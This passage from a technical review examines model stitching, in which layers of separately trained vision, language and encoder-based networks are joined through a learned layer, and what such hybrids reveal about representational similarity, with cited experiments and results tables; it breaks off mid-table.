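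They also started from the least-squares solution and continued training on the task. Performance improved while the transformed activations moved further from B's own. Some movement away was inevitable because training began at the closest possible fit, but the improvement means that the best linear copy of their usual input was not the most useful input for B's upper layers. In another run, they stitched a network to itself and penalized similarity, and CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy.

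A close direct match is therefore stronger evidence than a low penalty after task loss matching. It shows that A's lower layers contain much of what B's contain, in a form that one matrix can convert, whereas the low penalty shows only that some mixture of A's features works. Training on the task can also produce activations unlike any the recipient normally receives, a weakness that *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) discusses.

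High penalties can also be misleading, since one failed attempt at stitching is weak evidence that two networks are incompatible. Csiszárik and colleagues trained the same stitching layer from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Some of the random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well.

### Large vision models and the self-stitch control

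This training problem becomes severe in large models. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. Both have 24 layers. In a test of classifying satellite images, a simple classifier added to the intact models scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. With two layers from DINOv2 and the rest from SigLIP2, the joined network scored only 25.1% when trained with task loss matching.

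Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Network Transplanting*, had met a similar difficulty when joining frozen parts of image networks. They explain that a trained upper part responds usefully to only a small region of its possible inputs. If the new layer's output falls outside that region, the layer receives little information about how to correct it. Direct matching has a different weakness in deep networks, because small mismatches at the cut can grow through the frozen layers above.

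Mai and colleagues solved most of this problem with an intermediate method. They first trained the stitching layer to make the hybrid's final activations match those of the intact recipient, then trained it on the task. Accuracy with the cut after layer 2 rose from 25.1% to 51.7%.

Their stitching layer was a small two-layer network, which is more powerful than a linear layer, and they trained it on the test task. To measure its own contribution, they also placed it between the two halves of a single model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

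| Lower part → upper part | Cut after layer 6 | Cut after layer 14 | Cut after layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 41.5 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |

At layer 22, self-stitching raised DINOv2's score from 46.7% to 69.9%, so the stitching layer had learned much of the task. If the hybrids were compared only with the intact models, that gain would look like an effect of the transplant. At layer 6, self-stitching lowered both models' scores, although a stitching layer that passed its input through unchanged would have preserved them. Part of the drop in scores at shallow cuts therefore comes from the difficulty of training the stitching layer, not from a mismatch between networks.

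The mixed hybrids beat both self-stitched models at every cut in the table. Mai and colleagues conclude that the two models contribute complementary knowledge. The 2.3-point lead at layer 22 is smaller than the 9.3-point lead at layer 6, but it is easier to trust because training difficulties affect the comparison less at layer 22.

Results with CLIP, a weaker model on this task, suggest that the donor limits how well a hybrid can perform. Hybrids with CLIP's lower layers failed to match the stronger recipient, but those with CLIP's upper layers on top of a strong donor did well. Mai and colleagues suggest that weak lower layers discard details that no upper layers can recover. They also cite a critique that successful stitching may reflect similar clustering of the inputs rather than shared meaning.

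### Language models of different sizes

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger language models from the same family. They used direct matching to train two linear layers, one from the small model to the large and one back, and also trained the layers to undo each other. The table gives the loss on web text, where lower is better.

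| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small model's lower layers in the large | Large model's lower layers in the small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids as close to the original models, which is fair for GPT-2 but generous for Gemma. Putting the small Gemma model's layers into the large one carried a penalty of 0.92, or about 2.5 times the perplexity. No hybrid did better than the smaller model alone. This doesn't contradict the finding that better donors improve image networks, because direct matching fits the connecting layer to the recipient's own activations, so even a perfect fit would only equal the recipient.

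Results also depend on where the networks are cut. *KLAS* (2026) proposes choosing the cut by comparing what each layer already predicts about the next token. Its experiment joined lower blocks of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to upper blocks of one with 3 billion, then scored the hybrids' answers by word overlap with reference answers. Two hybrids cut this way scored 0.593 and 0.645, while slightly larger hybrids cut by layer count scored 0.576 and 0.631.

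Chen and colleagues used their linear layers mainly to transfer features. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that stands for something, such as the language of the text. If v is such a direction in the small model and P the matrix that maps its activations to the large model, then v · P should be the corresponding direction in the large one. They tested this in three ways:

- They trained a probe on the activations of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, then applied it to activations from the larger model after mapping them down. It was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model directly.
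- They computed directions that make Gemma reply in another language and moved them between the two Gemma models. The transfer worked nearly as well as a native direction for some languages and hardly at all for others.
- They transferred a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once. It needed further training in the larger Pythia model, but starting from the transferred version took 30% to 50% less computation at high levels of accuracy.

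To see which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. A feature that marks the last comma in a list stays active after such a change, while one for food does not. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while content features tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that a larger model's extra dimensions may mostly hold more specific meanings.

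These transfers show that the two models represent some of the same things at the chosen depths. They don't show which weights compute those representations, and the weights could be in any of the layers below.

### Language models with different architectures

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, joined a Pythia transformer to RWKV, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, use vectors of the same length, and split text into the same tokens. The stitching layer converts both models' activations to and from a shared format. It has 268.5 million parameters, much larger than the minimal layer of the vision studies, but the researchers trained it only to reconstruct each model's activations and to make the two models' versions of each token agree, never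 to predict text.

On new text, the stitching layer explained 56% of the variance in Pythia's activations when predicting them from RWKV's, and 59% in the other direction. After Kotama and colleagues shuffled the pairing of tokens, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Converting a model's activations to the shared format and back to the same model recovered 71% of the variance for Pythia and 70% for RWKV. By that measure, two thirds or more of the unexplained variance would remain even if the model stayed the same.

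The hybrids could answer multiple-choice science questions, but none matched Pythia alone. The hybrid with five layers from Pythia and 27 from RWKV did not differ significantly in accuracy from RWKV alone. The hybrids' predictions became much worse on Wikipedia articles, which differ from the instructions and answers used to train the stitching layer. The penalty may therefore be low on one kind of text but not on another.

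Kotama and colleagues paired layers by number, joining layer 5 to layer 6 and so on. But when they fitted a linear map between every pair of layers, it explained 87% of the variance on average for layers with the same number and 84% for the others. Both figures are too high because they fitted and tested the maps on the same text, but the difference between them is small. Two layers can therefore match well without holding any particular knowledge at the same depth.

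## Connected networks that work without sharing information

Most stitching experiments join two networks at matching depths, and researchers often take a small drop in performance as a sign that both networks represent similar things there. Several teams have tested this interpretation by joining parts that should not fit together, and many of those hybrids also work.

### Late layers feeding early ones

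Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets of different designs on CIFAR10, each to more than 90% accuracy. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of donor and recipient, they connected every block of the donor to every block of the recipient, resizing the activations where their shapes differed.

They expected each donor layer to work only with recipient layers at about the same depth. Instead, accuracy was close to 90% whenever the donor's layer was at least as deep, relative to its network, as the recipient's. If a donor with I layers supplies its first i, and a recipient with J layers drops its first j, the hybrid worked when

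j / J ≤ i / I

The output of a donor's last block could enter a recipient near its first block, so the image passed through nearly two full networks. Joins that skipped layers performed poorly. Most hybrids with one untrained half also performed poorly, which suggests that the stitching layer had not learned the task by itself.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Late layers may have discarded most of the image and kept mainly its class, so the stitching layer only has to pass on the class. Or the stitching layer may produce activations unlike any the recipient normally receives, which happen to lead to the right answer. The researchers tested the second explanation by measuring how far the activations were from the recipient's usual ones, but the differences were too small and irregular to show whether it was right.

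Stitching in the other direction, from early layers to late ones, fails even though early layers contain at least as much information about an image as late ones, since a layer can't add information that the layers before it have lost. The failure must therefore come from the form of the information. The hybrid skips processing that a simple stitching layer can't do.

### Layers that match others better than themselves

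András Balogh and Márk Jelasity turned this observation into a test in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR10, varying only the random start. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself, and in the other networks, which should be the layer at the same position. The table shows the percentage of correct matches for each method.

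| Method | Same network: ResNet | Same network: transformer | Other network: ResNet | Other network: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching layer trained on the task, scored by accuracy | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, scored by closeness of fit | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Guessing | 13 | 8 | 13 | 8 |

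When the stitching layers were trained on the task, a transformer layer was most similar to itself only 24% of the time. The training must have caused this, because every stitching layer started from the direct-matching solution, which leaves the activations unchanged when a layer is joined to itself. Some of these errors may be near-ties, in which many joins reach almost the same accuracy and the highest score is due to chance. But a measure that gives distant layers almost the same score is of little use for distinguishing them.

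Balogh and Jelasity then examined the stitching layers' output. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the activations that CIFAR10 images normally cause from those caused by unrelated pictures. The detector could usually distinguish the output of a task-trained stitching layer from the recipient's normal activations, often perfectly, even though most hybrids were highly accurate. This is good evidence for the explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm.

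Direct matching avoids this error because it fits the recipient's normal activations and never uses the labels. Directly matched hybrids were accurate only when their activations looked normal to the detector. Balogh and Jelasity also removed information from a layer's activations in steps, and the direct-matching score fell roughly in line with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on what remained, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92. When comparing different transformers, however, direct matching found the corresponding layer hardly more often than guessing would.

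### Networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, controlled which cues their networks could learn by placing MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained the recipient on digits with random background colours, so it had to learn shape. They trained one donor to classify the colour, with digits chosen at random, and another on the backgrounds alone, so it could learn only colour.

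They trained and tested the stitching layer on images in which each digit always had its own colour. The intact shape network classified 97.8% of these correctly. Replacing its layers before the first residual block with those of either colour donor raised this to 99.9%, and the hybrids also beat the intact shape network at the four later cuts. Going by the penalty, a network that knows only colours can replace the lower layers of one that relies on shape.

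A negative penalty doesn't reliably mean that the donor's layers are better than the recipient's own, because two networks can each improve the other. The colour-only donor improved the shape network, but the shape donor also improved the colour-only network, from 68.6% to 98.5%. Joining the shape network to itself gave 99.5%, so most of the shape network's gain came from training a stitching layer on the new images. The finding by Bansal and colleagues that donors trained on more data make better hybrids is less affected by this problem, because they compared several donors with the same recipient.

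A colour network might still pass on traces of the digit's shape without using them. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a recipient that was trained on greyscale digits and scored 99.0% on that task. They then trained and tested the stitching layer on plain patches of colour, which contained no digits. The hybrid classified 100% of the patches correctly at every cut.

An untrained donor also reached 100% in this test, so the hybrid's success isn't even evidence that a donor has learned anything. Ten colours are so easy to distinguish that random layers keep them apart, and a linear classifier on an untrained ResNet's activations identified the colour every time.

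In another experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a network that classifies greyscale digits, joined it to itself with a stitching layer, and shifted every label by one, so that the correct label for a picture of a 7 was 8. When the cut was at a later layer, the hybrid matched the intact network's 99% accuracy. The stitching layer had learned to turn activations for one digit into activations that the upper layers classify as the next. A hybrid can therefore score well even when the same activations represent different things on either side of the cut.

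### Other tasks, other data and random noise

Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50-layer ResNets and harder data. Stylized ImageNet contains ImageNet pictures repainted so that local texture no longer reveals the class. Training on it pushes a network to use shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks rely more on texture. Another network learned to recognise ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound.

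The most extreme test used no donor. For each class, the researchers drew one random vector the same size as the recipient's input at the cut, then added noise to it to make many samples of that class. These samples replaced the donor's activations. The table shows the percentage of samples each hybrid classified correctly.

| Donor → recipient | Cut before block 1 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Recipient alone |
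|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

Each hybrid classified the donor's kind of data. The last column gives the recipient's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, which gives the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary photographs because it was higher than on its own images. The two figures in a row can therefore come from tasks of different difficulty, so a score above the last column does not show much by itself. The birdsong network's improvement on photographs is more informative. Alone, it got only 6.6% right, which is worse than guessing, but its final classifier got 88.4% right when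 it received the ImageNet network's activations through a stitching layer.

That result is less strange than it sounds, because when the cut is just before the final classifier, the ImageNet network has already done nearly all the processing. The birdsong network supplies only ten outputs to which the stitching layer can assign the classes. The noise result is harder to dismiss, because it already appears at block 3, where much of the recipient is still in use, and there is no donor to do the processing.

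Smith and colleagues also got a recipient network trained on digits to classify noise. In another experiment, they used a stitching layer to connect autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and rebuild the image from it. When the layer passed one autoencoder's code for a piece of clothing to another, the second autoencoder produced a recognisable digit.

### How ten clusters of noise can be enough

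For example, a recipient might recognise the digits 0 to 9. For each digit k, we record the activations t_k that one clear picture of k causes at the cut. The upper layers then output k whenever they receive t_k.

Now make ten clusters of noise, each sample being a list of ten numbers. The centre of cluster k has a 1 in the place for digit k and 0 everywhere else. Build the stitching matrix W by stacking t_0 to t_9 as its rows. The centre of cluster 3 then gives

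(0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) · W = t_3

and the upper layers answer 3. A noisy sample from the same cluster gives nearly the same result:

(0.05, 0, −0.02, 0.97, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) · W = 0.97 · t_3 + 0.05 · t_0 − 0.02 · t_2

This is close to t_3, so the answer will normally still be 3. The matrix stores ten inputs that the recipient can already classify, and the noise, which doesn't resemble a digit, only selects one of them.

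The centres don't have to be this tidy. Ten random vectors with ten or more numbers each are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Some matrix will then send each to its chosen t_k. The same holds for 1,000 ImageNet classes at the last cut, where a 50-layer ResNet has 2,048 activations. At earlier cuts, the stitching layer must apply the same small map at every position in the image, so it can't set the whole input freely. That may be why noise failed before block 1, though Smith and colleagues think longer training might also have helped.

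If the hybrid works because the clusters are separate, blurring them should lower its accuracy. When Smith and colleagues widened the noise around each centre from 0.5 to 1.0, the hybrid's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The digit recipient's own accuracy was 98%, so they could make the penalty negative, zero or positive by choosing the amount of noise.

### What a perfect stitch requires

The noise and the digit images do have something in common, namely the labels, because Smith and colleagues assigned each cluster to a class. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that this is all a stitch needs. Let Y be the label, Z_A the donor's activations at the cut and Z_B the recipient's. If the recipient's upper layers make the best possible use of Z_B, and the stitching layer can be any function, a hybrid can match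 the recipient exactly when

I(Z_B ; Y | Z_A) = 0

The left side is the information Z_B adds about the label once Z_A is known. The condition does not include the input image, so it does not matter whether the donor identified the class from shape, colour or birdsong. With ten equally common classes, the label carries only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per image. If the stitching layer is linear, the condition covers only information that this layer and the upper layers can use.

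A task with finer distinctions therefore gives a stricter test. Almudévar and Ortega measured the similarity of the same pairs of layers on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and on the 20 broader groups those classes belong to. Similarity was almost always at least as high on the broad groups, because two networks can discard different details and still agree on the group.

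The condition also applies in only one direction, since Z_A may contain everything Z_B does about the label and more. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks, joins often worked much better one way than the other. Arguing that two layers contain the same information about the label requires stitching in both directions, and even then the layers may differ greatly in their other information.

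### Matching every later layer

Direct matching penalizes differences that don't affect the output of the recipient's later layers, and it can miss small differences that those layers amplify. When Mai and colleagues matched the recipient's final activations instead, the final activations were much closer, and the activations at the cut were about as close as with direct matching.

Functional Latent Alignment, or FuLA, combines both aims. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, train the stitching layer to minimize the average, over all layers l from the cut to the last one before the output, of

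‖h_l(x) − b_l(x)‖ / ‖b_l(x)‖

Here b_l(x) is the intact recipient's activation at layer l for image x, and h_l(x) is the hybrid's. The formula doesn't use the labels, and it divides by the size of b_l(x) so that layers with large activations don't dominate.

To compare the methods, Athanasiadis and colleagues added a small marker that revealed the class to each image used for training the stitching layer. Neither network had been trained on such markers. Layers trained on the task came to rely on them and were less accurate on clean images, while layers trained by direct matching or FuLA stayed accurate on clean images. In another test, they trained the stitching layer on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Task training made hybrids of two easily fooled networks resistant to such images, though neither original network was, and made the hybrids less accurate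 on ordinary images. FuLA did not have this effect, and its hybrids were generally more accurate than those from direct matching.

With FuLA, late layers could still feed much earlier ones, as Hernandez and colleagues had found. Athanasiadis and colleagues take this to be a real property of the networks, not a side effect of training on labels. They also argue that Balogh and Jelasity made direct matching look weaker than it is by fitting it to only 100 images.

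FuLA and direct matching did not always prevent the stitching layer from exploiting markers either. A 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reports a more serious failure. The researchers trained a donor on CIFAR10 images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. On normal images this donor did barely better than guessing. They then joined it to a normal CIFAR10 network, using images with the pixel. With either FuLA or direct matching, the hybrid's predictions agreed closely with the recipient's when the cut was deep enough, as Smith and colleagues would predict.

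To fix this, the researchers test what the donor doesn't use. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it causes almost the same activations in the donor at the cut as the image did. A donor that relies on one pixel can't distinguish a photograph of a cat from noise with the cat pixel in it, but the recipient responds to the two very differently. The researchers train the stitching layer to reproduce the recipient's responses to these artificial images, then test it on real ones. If the recipient uses information that the donor doesn't, the stitching layer learns the wrong conversion and the hybrid fails.

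On this test, agreement for the pixel donor quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. A donor that differed from the recipient only in its random start kept much more of its agreement. The test also greatly reduced the use of unfamiliar markers. The test works only when the stitching layer learns from the recipient's responses. When the layer learned from the true labels instead, the pixel donor still appeared compatible.

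In a large vision transformer, the version of the stricter test that matches only the recipient's outputs failed even when the researchers joined the network to itself, where the right solution is to change nothing. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of similarity to check such tests against.

### What success and failure support

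A successful stitch shows that the donor's activations separate the classes in a way that the stitching layer and the recipient's upper layers can use. Comparing the result with that of an untrained donor, at the same cut and on the same images, shows whether the donor's training produced this separation. The recipient's performance when stitched to itself helps show how much the stitching layer contributed.

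Comparisons between donors are the most reliable. Lenc and Vedaldi used the same recipient, cuts and stitching-layer training for every donor, so the higher error with deep layers from the Places network probably reflects what the donors had learned. The low penalties that Bansal and colleagues measured for self-supervised donors show that training without labels separated the classes well, but not that these donors used the same features as a network trained with labels.

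Neither result shows which of the donor's layers produced the separation. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes this point about hybrids that combine layers from a language model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Transplanting the early layers of one version into the other was enough to transfer a difference in the model's judgments, but the paper notes that the difference may not arise in those layers.

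Balogh and Jelasity argue that task training can still provide evidence that two layers are *not* similar. This is reasonable, because if a stitching layer fails even though it can use any trick, that suggests a real incompatibility. But the argument assumes that training found a good solution, which does not always happen. When Mai and colleagues joined two large vision models after layer 2, direct matching reached 49.4% accuracy, about twice that of task training at the same cut. A failure is therefore weak evidence of incompatibility until several training methods have failed and the recipient has worked when joined to itself at that cut.

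Even a well-trained stitching layer can fail for reasons unrelated to compatibility. The hybrid of Stylized and ordinary ImageNet networks classified at most 49.2% of repainted images correctly, compared with the recipient's 76.1% on photographs. But the intact Stylized network classified only 56.2% of the same repainted images correctly, so most of the gap is probably because the images are hard or the donor had learned them poorly.

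## Replacing a whole encoder

An encoder passes its activations to the rest of the system, which may be a small classifier, a decoder that writes a translation or a large language model. Encoders are convenient to replace because the rest of the system gets information about the input only through the encoder's output.

Researchers can then retrain the reader or keep it fixed. As with other transplants, a retrained reader may itself raise the score, and a fixed one may be unable to use the new encoder's output.

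### An untrained encoder as the baseline

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested how much sentence encoders gain from training. They built three encoders that used fixed random weights to combine pretrained word vectors, which represent the meanings of single words. The simplest multiplied every word vector by the same random matrix and pooled the results, ignoring word order. The other two were random recurrent networks, which process words in sequence. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on each encoder's output.

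They compared these with two trained encoders. InferSent was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences. The table shows percentage accuracy on four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Best random encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 80.0 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
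| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 83.1 | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Average gap to best random encoder, all ten tasks | – | +1.7 | −0.4 |

InferSent scores 83.4% on product reviews with its trained encoder and 80.0% with random encoder weights. The word vectors and the classifier account for the 80.0%, so training the encoder added only 3.4 points. What the encoder learned is therefore measured by the gap between the two scores, not by the raw score.

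The random encoder also needs the same output size as the trained one, because giving the classifier more numbers can raise its accuracy. On a task of sorting questions by type, the larger size raised accuracy from 81.5% for pooled word vectors with 300 numbers to 88.8% for a random projection to 4,096 numbers.

SkipThought's negative gap doesn't show that it learned nothing, because it used older word vectors than the random encoders. Most of the ten standard tasks also depend more on individual words than on word order, and training had made word order easier for a classifier to detect but individual words harder. When the classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, SkipThought scored 69.4%, the best random recurrent network 62.9% and the random projection 49.8%. When it had to identify which word a sentence contained, SkipThought scored 79.9% and the random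 projection 97.1%.

Pretraining the encoder matters much more in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained language models on images with text, feeding in the images through a frozen pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, a randomly initialized encoder with the same architecture, or a single linear layer. Unlike Wieting and Kiela, they trained the random encoder along with the rest of the model.

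They separated what the model gets from the image from what it gets from the text by scoring the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image:

total image information = loss(grey) − loss(real)

layout information = loss(shuffled) − loss(real)

On scanned documents, a model with the pretrained encoder got 0.70 nats of information from the layout, and the same model with a linear layer instead got 0.06. (An increase of 0.7 nats in loss roughly halves the probability the model gives the correct token.) With shuffled images, the two models had almost the same loss on five of six image types. The encoder's advantage therefore came mostly from using the arrangement of an image's parts, including the order of letters in printed text.

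The random encoder, tested in a smaller model, extracted no more layout information than the linear layer during its first 8 billion training tokens. So the benefit came from the pretrained weights, not the architecture, at least early in training. The amount of layout information extracted grows slowly during training, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Large public models with no separate encoder extracted 0.53 to 0.76 nats from the same documents, close to the 0.65 to 0.82 nats for recent models with one. A pretrained encoder is one source of this ability, but a language model can also learn it in its own layers.

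### Freezing or copying parts of a translation model

Thompson, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018), in *Freezing Subnetworks to Analyze Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*, asked which part of a translation model has to change when the model is adapted to a new subject. They trained recurrent models to translate German, Russian and Korean into English on film subtitles, plus news and other text for German and Russian, and then continued training on patent abstracts. In some runs they froze one of the model's five parts (the encoder, the decoder, the output layer and two sets of word embeddings), and in others all but one. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

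With any one part frozen, the German and Russian models scored at most 0.9 points lower than with full training. When only the encoder was trained, the German model still gained 20.1 points, 3.8 fewer than with full training, and the Russian model ended only 0.2 points short. The encoder holds just 3.7 million of the model's 56 million weights. Changing the encoder was nearly sufficient for the adaptation, but not necessary. In Korean, where the original model was very poor at patents, freezing the decoder lowered the final score by 3.8 points and freezing the encoder lowered it by 3.3.

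When one part is frozen, the others evidently compensate. The German encoder's weights also moved more than five times as far when it was trained alone as when all the parts were trained together. A part that can learn a new subject by itself is therefore not necessarily where the model normally learns it. Thompson and colleagues urge caution in interpreting changes to any single part.

For *In Neural Machine Translation, What Does Transfer Learning Transfer?*, Aji, Bogoychev and colleagues (2020) copied parts of a model instead. The donors translated between English and German, and the recipients learned to translate Burmese, Indonesian or Turkish into English from much less data. They copied the embeddings, the inner layers (the rest of the encoder and decoder), or both, and then trained the whole model. The table shows BLEU scores averaged over two donors.

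| Copied from the donor | Burmese | Indonesian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17.7 | 27.5 | 20.3 |
| Inner layers only | 12.2 | 25.1 | 19.4 |
| Embeddings only | 3.2 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Nothing | 4.0 | 20.6 | 19.0 |

Transplanting the inner layers alone gives a recovery score of about 0.6 for Burmese and 0.66 for Indonesian. The effect of transplanting the embeddings depends strongly on the inner layers. In Burmese, the embeddings added 5.5 points when the inner layers were also transplanted, but subtracted 0.8 points when transplanted alone.

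The embeddings also had to go to the right tokens. When Aji and colleagues assigned them to tokens at random, the Indonesian score fell to about 24, lower than when they copied no embeddings. They got the 27.5 in the table by matching tokens that the two languages share. Both runs copied the same embedding values, so the difference came entirely from which tokens in the recipient's vocabulary received them.

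Even donors trained only to copy random sequences helped slightly, much like the procedural donors described earlier. Aji and colleagues claim only sufficiency, not necessity, because several parts of a model may carry the same information.

### Describing an input by its similarities

A trained stitching layer can join an encoder to a reader from a separately trained system, but it may learn part of the task itself. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid the stitching layer by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. If e(x) is the encoder's output for input x, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the reader receives

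r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)) )

where cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Suppose one encoder places an input at (1, 0) and two anchors at (0, 1) and (1, 1). The input's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0 and 0.71. A second encoder has learned the same arrangement, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, so the input is at (0, 2) and the anchors are at (−2, 0) and (−2, 2). The coordinates have all changed, but the similarities are still 0 and 0.71, so a reader trained on similarities can use either encoder. This works only to the extent that the angles match in both encoders, and the reader must be trained on similarities from the start.

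Moschella and colleagues tested the method on four pretrained language encoders. They trained a classifier on one encoder, then connected it to another with no further training. The scores are F1, which reflects both missed and false answers and has a maximum of 100.

| Task | Ordinary activations: own encoder | Ordinary activations: swapped | Similarities: own encoder | Similarities: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
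| Type of question | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Product review, two ratings | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Product review, finer ratings | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

With ordinary activations, swapping the encoder reduced most scores to about the level of guessing. Using similarities instead prevented most of that loss, but lowered scores by 1 to 6 points before any swap. The method also worked across languages. A classifier trained on English reviews scored 82.8 with a Spanish encoder and 65.7 with a Japanese one, compared with 90.1 in English.

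The losses that remain can occur even when the new encoder's output contains the information the task needs. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer scored 76.4 with a classifier trained on its own similarities, but only 48.3 with one trained on a larger transformer's, because the second classifier couldn't use all the information in the small encoder's output. On a 20-class task, the same swap lowered the score only from 88.9 to 84.3, so conversion errors matter less when the task needs only broad distinctions.

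*R3L (2024)* applied the similarity method to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In these agents, a controller reads the encoder's output and chooses actions. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) compared that method with a linear map calculated from matching video frames, which works on agents that have already finished training. In a car-racing game, directly joining encoders and controllers from different agents gave an average score of 175, even when both had learned on the same green background. The similarity method scored 781 and the linear map 822. In a spacecraft-landing game, hybrids using the linear map still scored far below normal agents, perhaps because small conversion errors are enough to cause a crash.

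### Lost knowledge or a mismatched interface

Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, produced a particularly clear mismatch. They wanted to train an image encoder with a small language model and then move it to a larger one. They made the small model by replacing 11 of Llama-3B's 28 layers with a single trained layer. They tested the encoder with the small model, then connected it to the full Llama-3B without further training. The tests included POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, and SEED-Bench, a broader multiple-choice test.

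| Small model used to train the encoder | POPE: small model | POPE: full model | SEED-Bench: small model | SEED-Bench: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers replaced, early layers unchanged | 70.4 | 80.1 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| Late layers replaced, early layers retrained | 84.4 | 22.3 | 59.8 | 40.7 |
| Early layers replaced | 63.2 | 2.7 | 25.8 | 25.3 |

The encoder that scored best in its own system had the largest drop in score when it was transplanted into the full model. Its weights didn't change, so it can't have lost any knowledge. It had adapted to early layers that no longer matched those of the full model. The score of 22.3 on yes-or-no questions is well below what guessing would give, which suggests that the full model often failed to give a usable answer.

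Engineers can reduce this problem by fixing the interface in advance. In *LegoSLM*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a speech encoder output a probability for each token in a language model's vocabulary. They used these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the language model's token embeddings, which became the model's input. After fine-tuning, the language model could work with a different speech encoder without retraining, whereas a version that received the encoder's raw activations could not. The fixed interface reduced accuracy only slightly before the swap, with 5.6% of words wrong compared with 5.5% without it. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) similarly uses a codebook shared between an image encoder and a language model. An encoder adapted using one small language model raised the average accuracy of a different, larger one from 46.7% to 60.0%.

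When the interface isn't fixed, researchers can measure the effect of a new connection by sending the original encoder's output through it. Zeng and She (2026) did this in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* with two robot-control models, SmolVLA and the larger π0.5. They replaced each model's image encoder and trained only a small connector. The table shows the error in predicting recorded robot movements on two sets of tasks, from one run each.

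| Model and tasks | Original encoder, original connector | Original encoder, new connector | Replacement (SigLIP), new connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, spatial | 0.054 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
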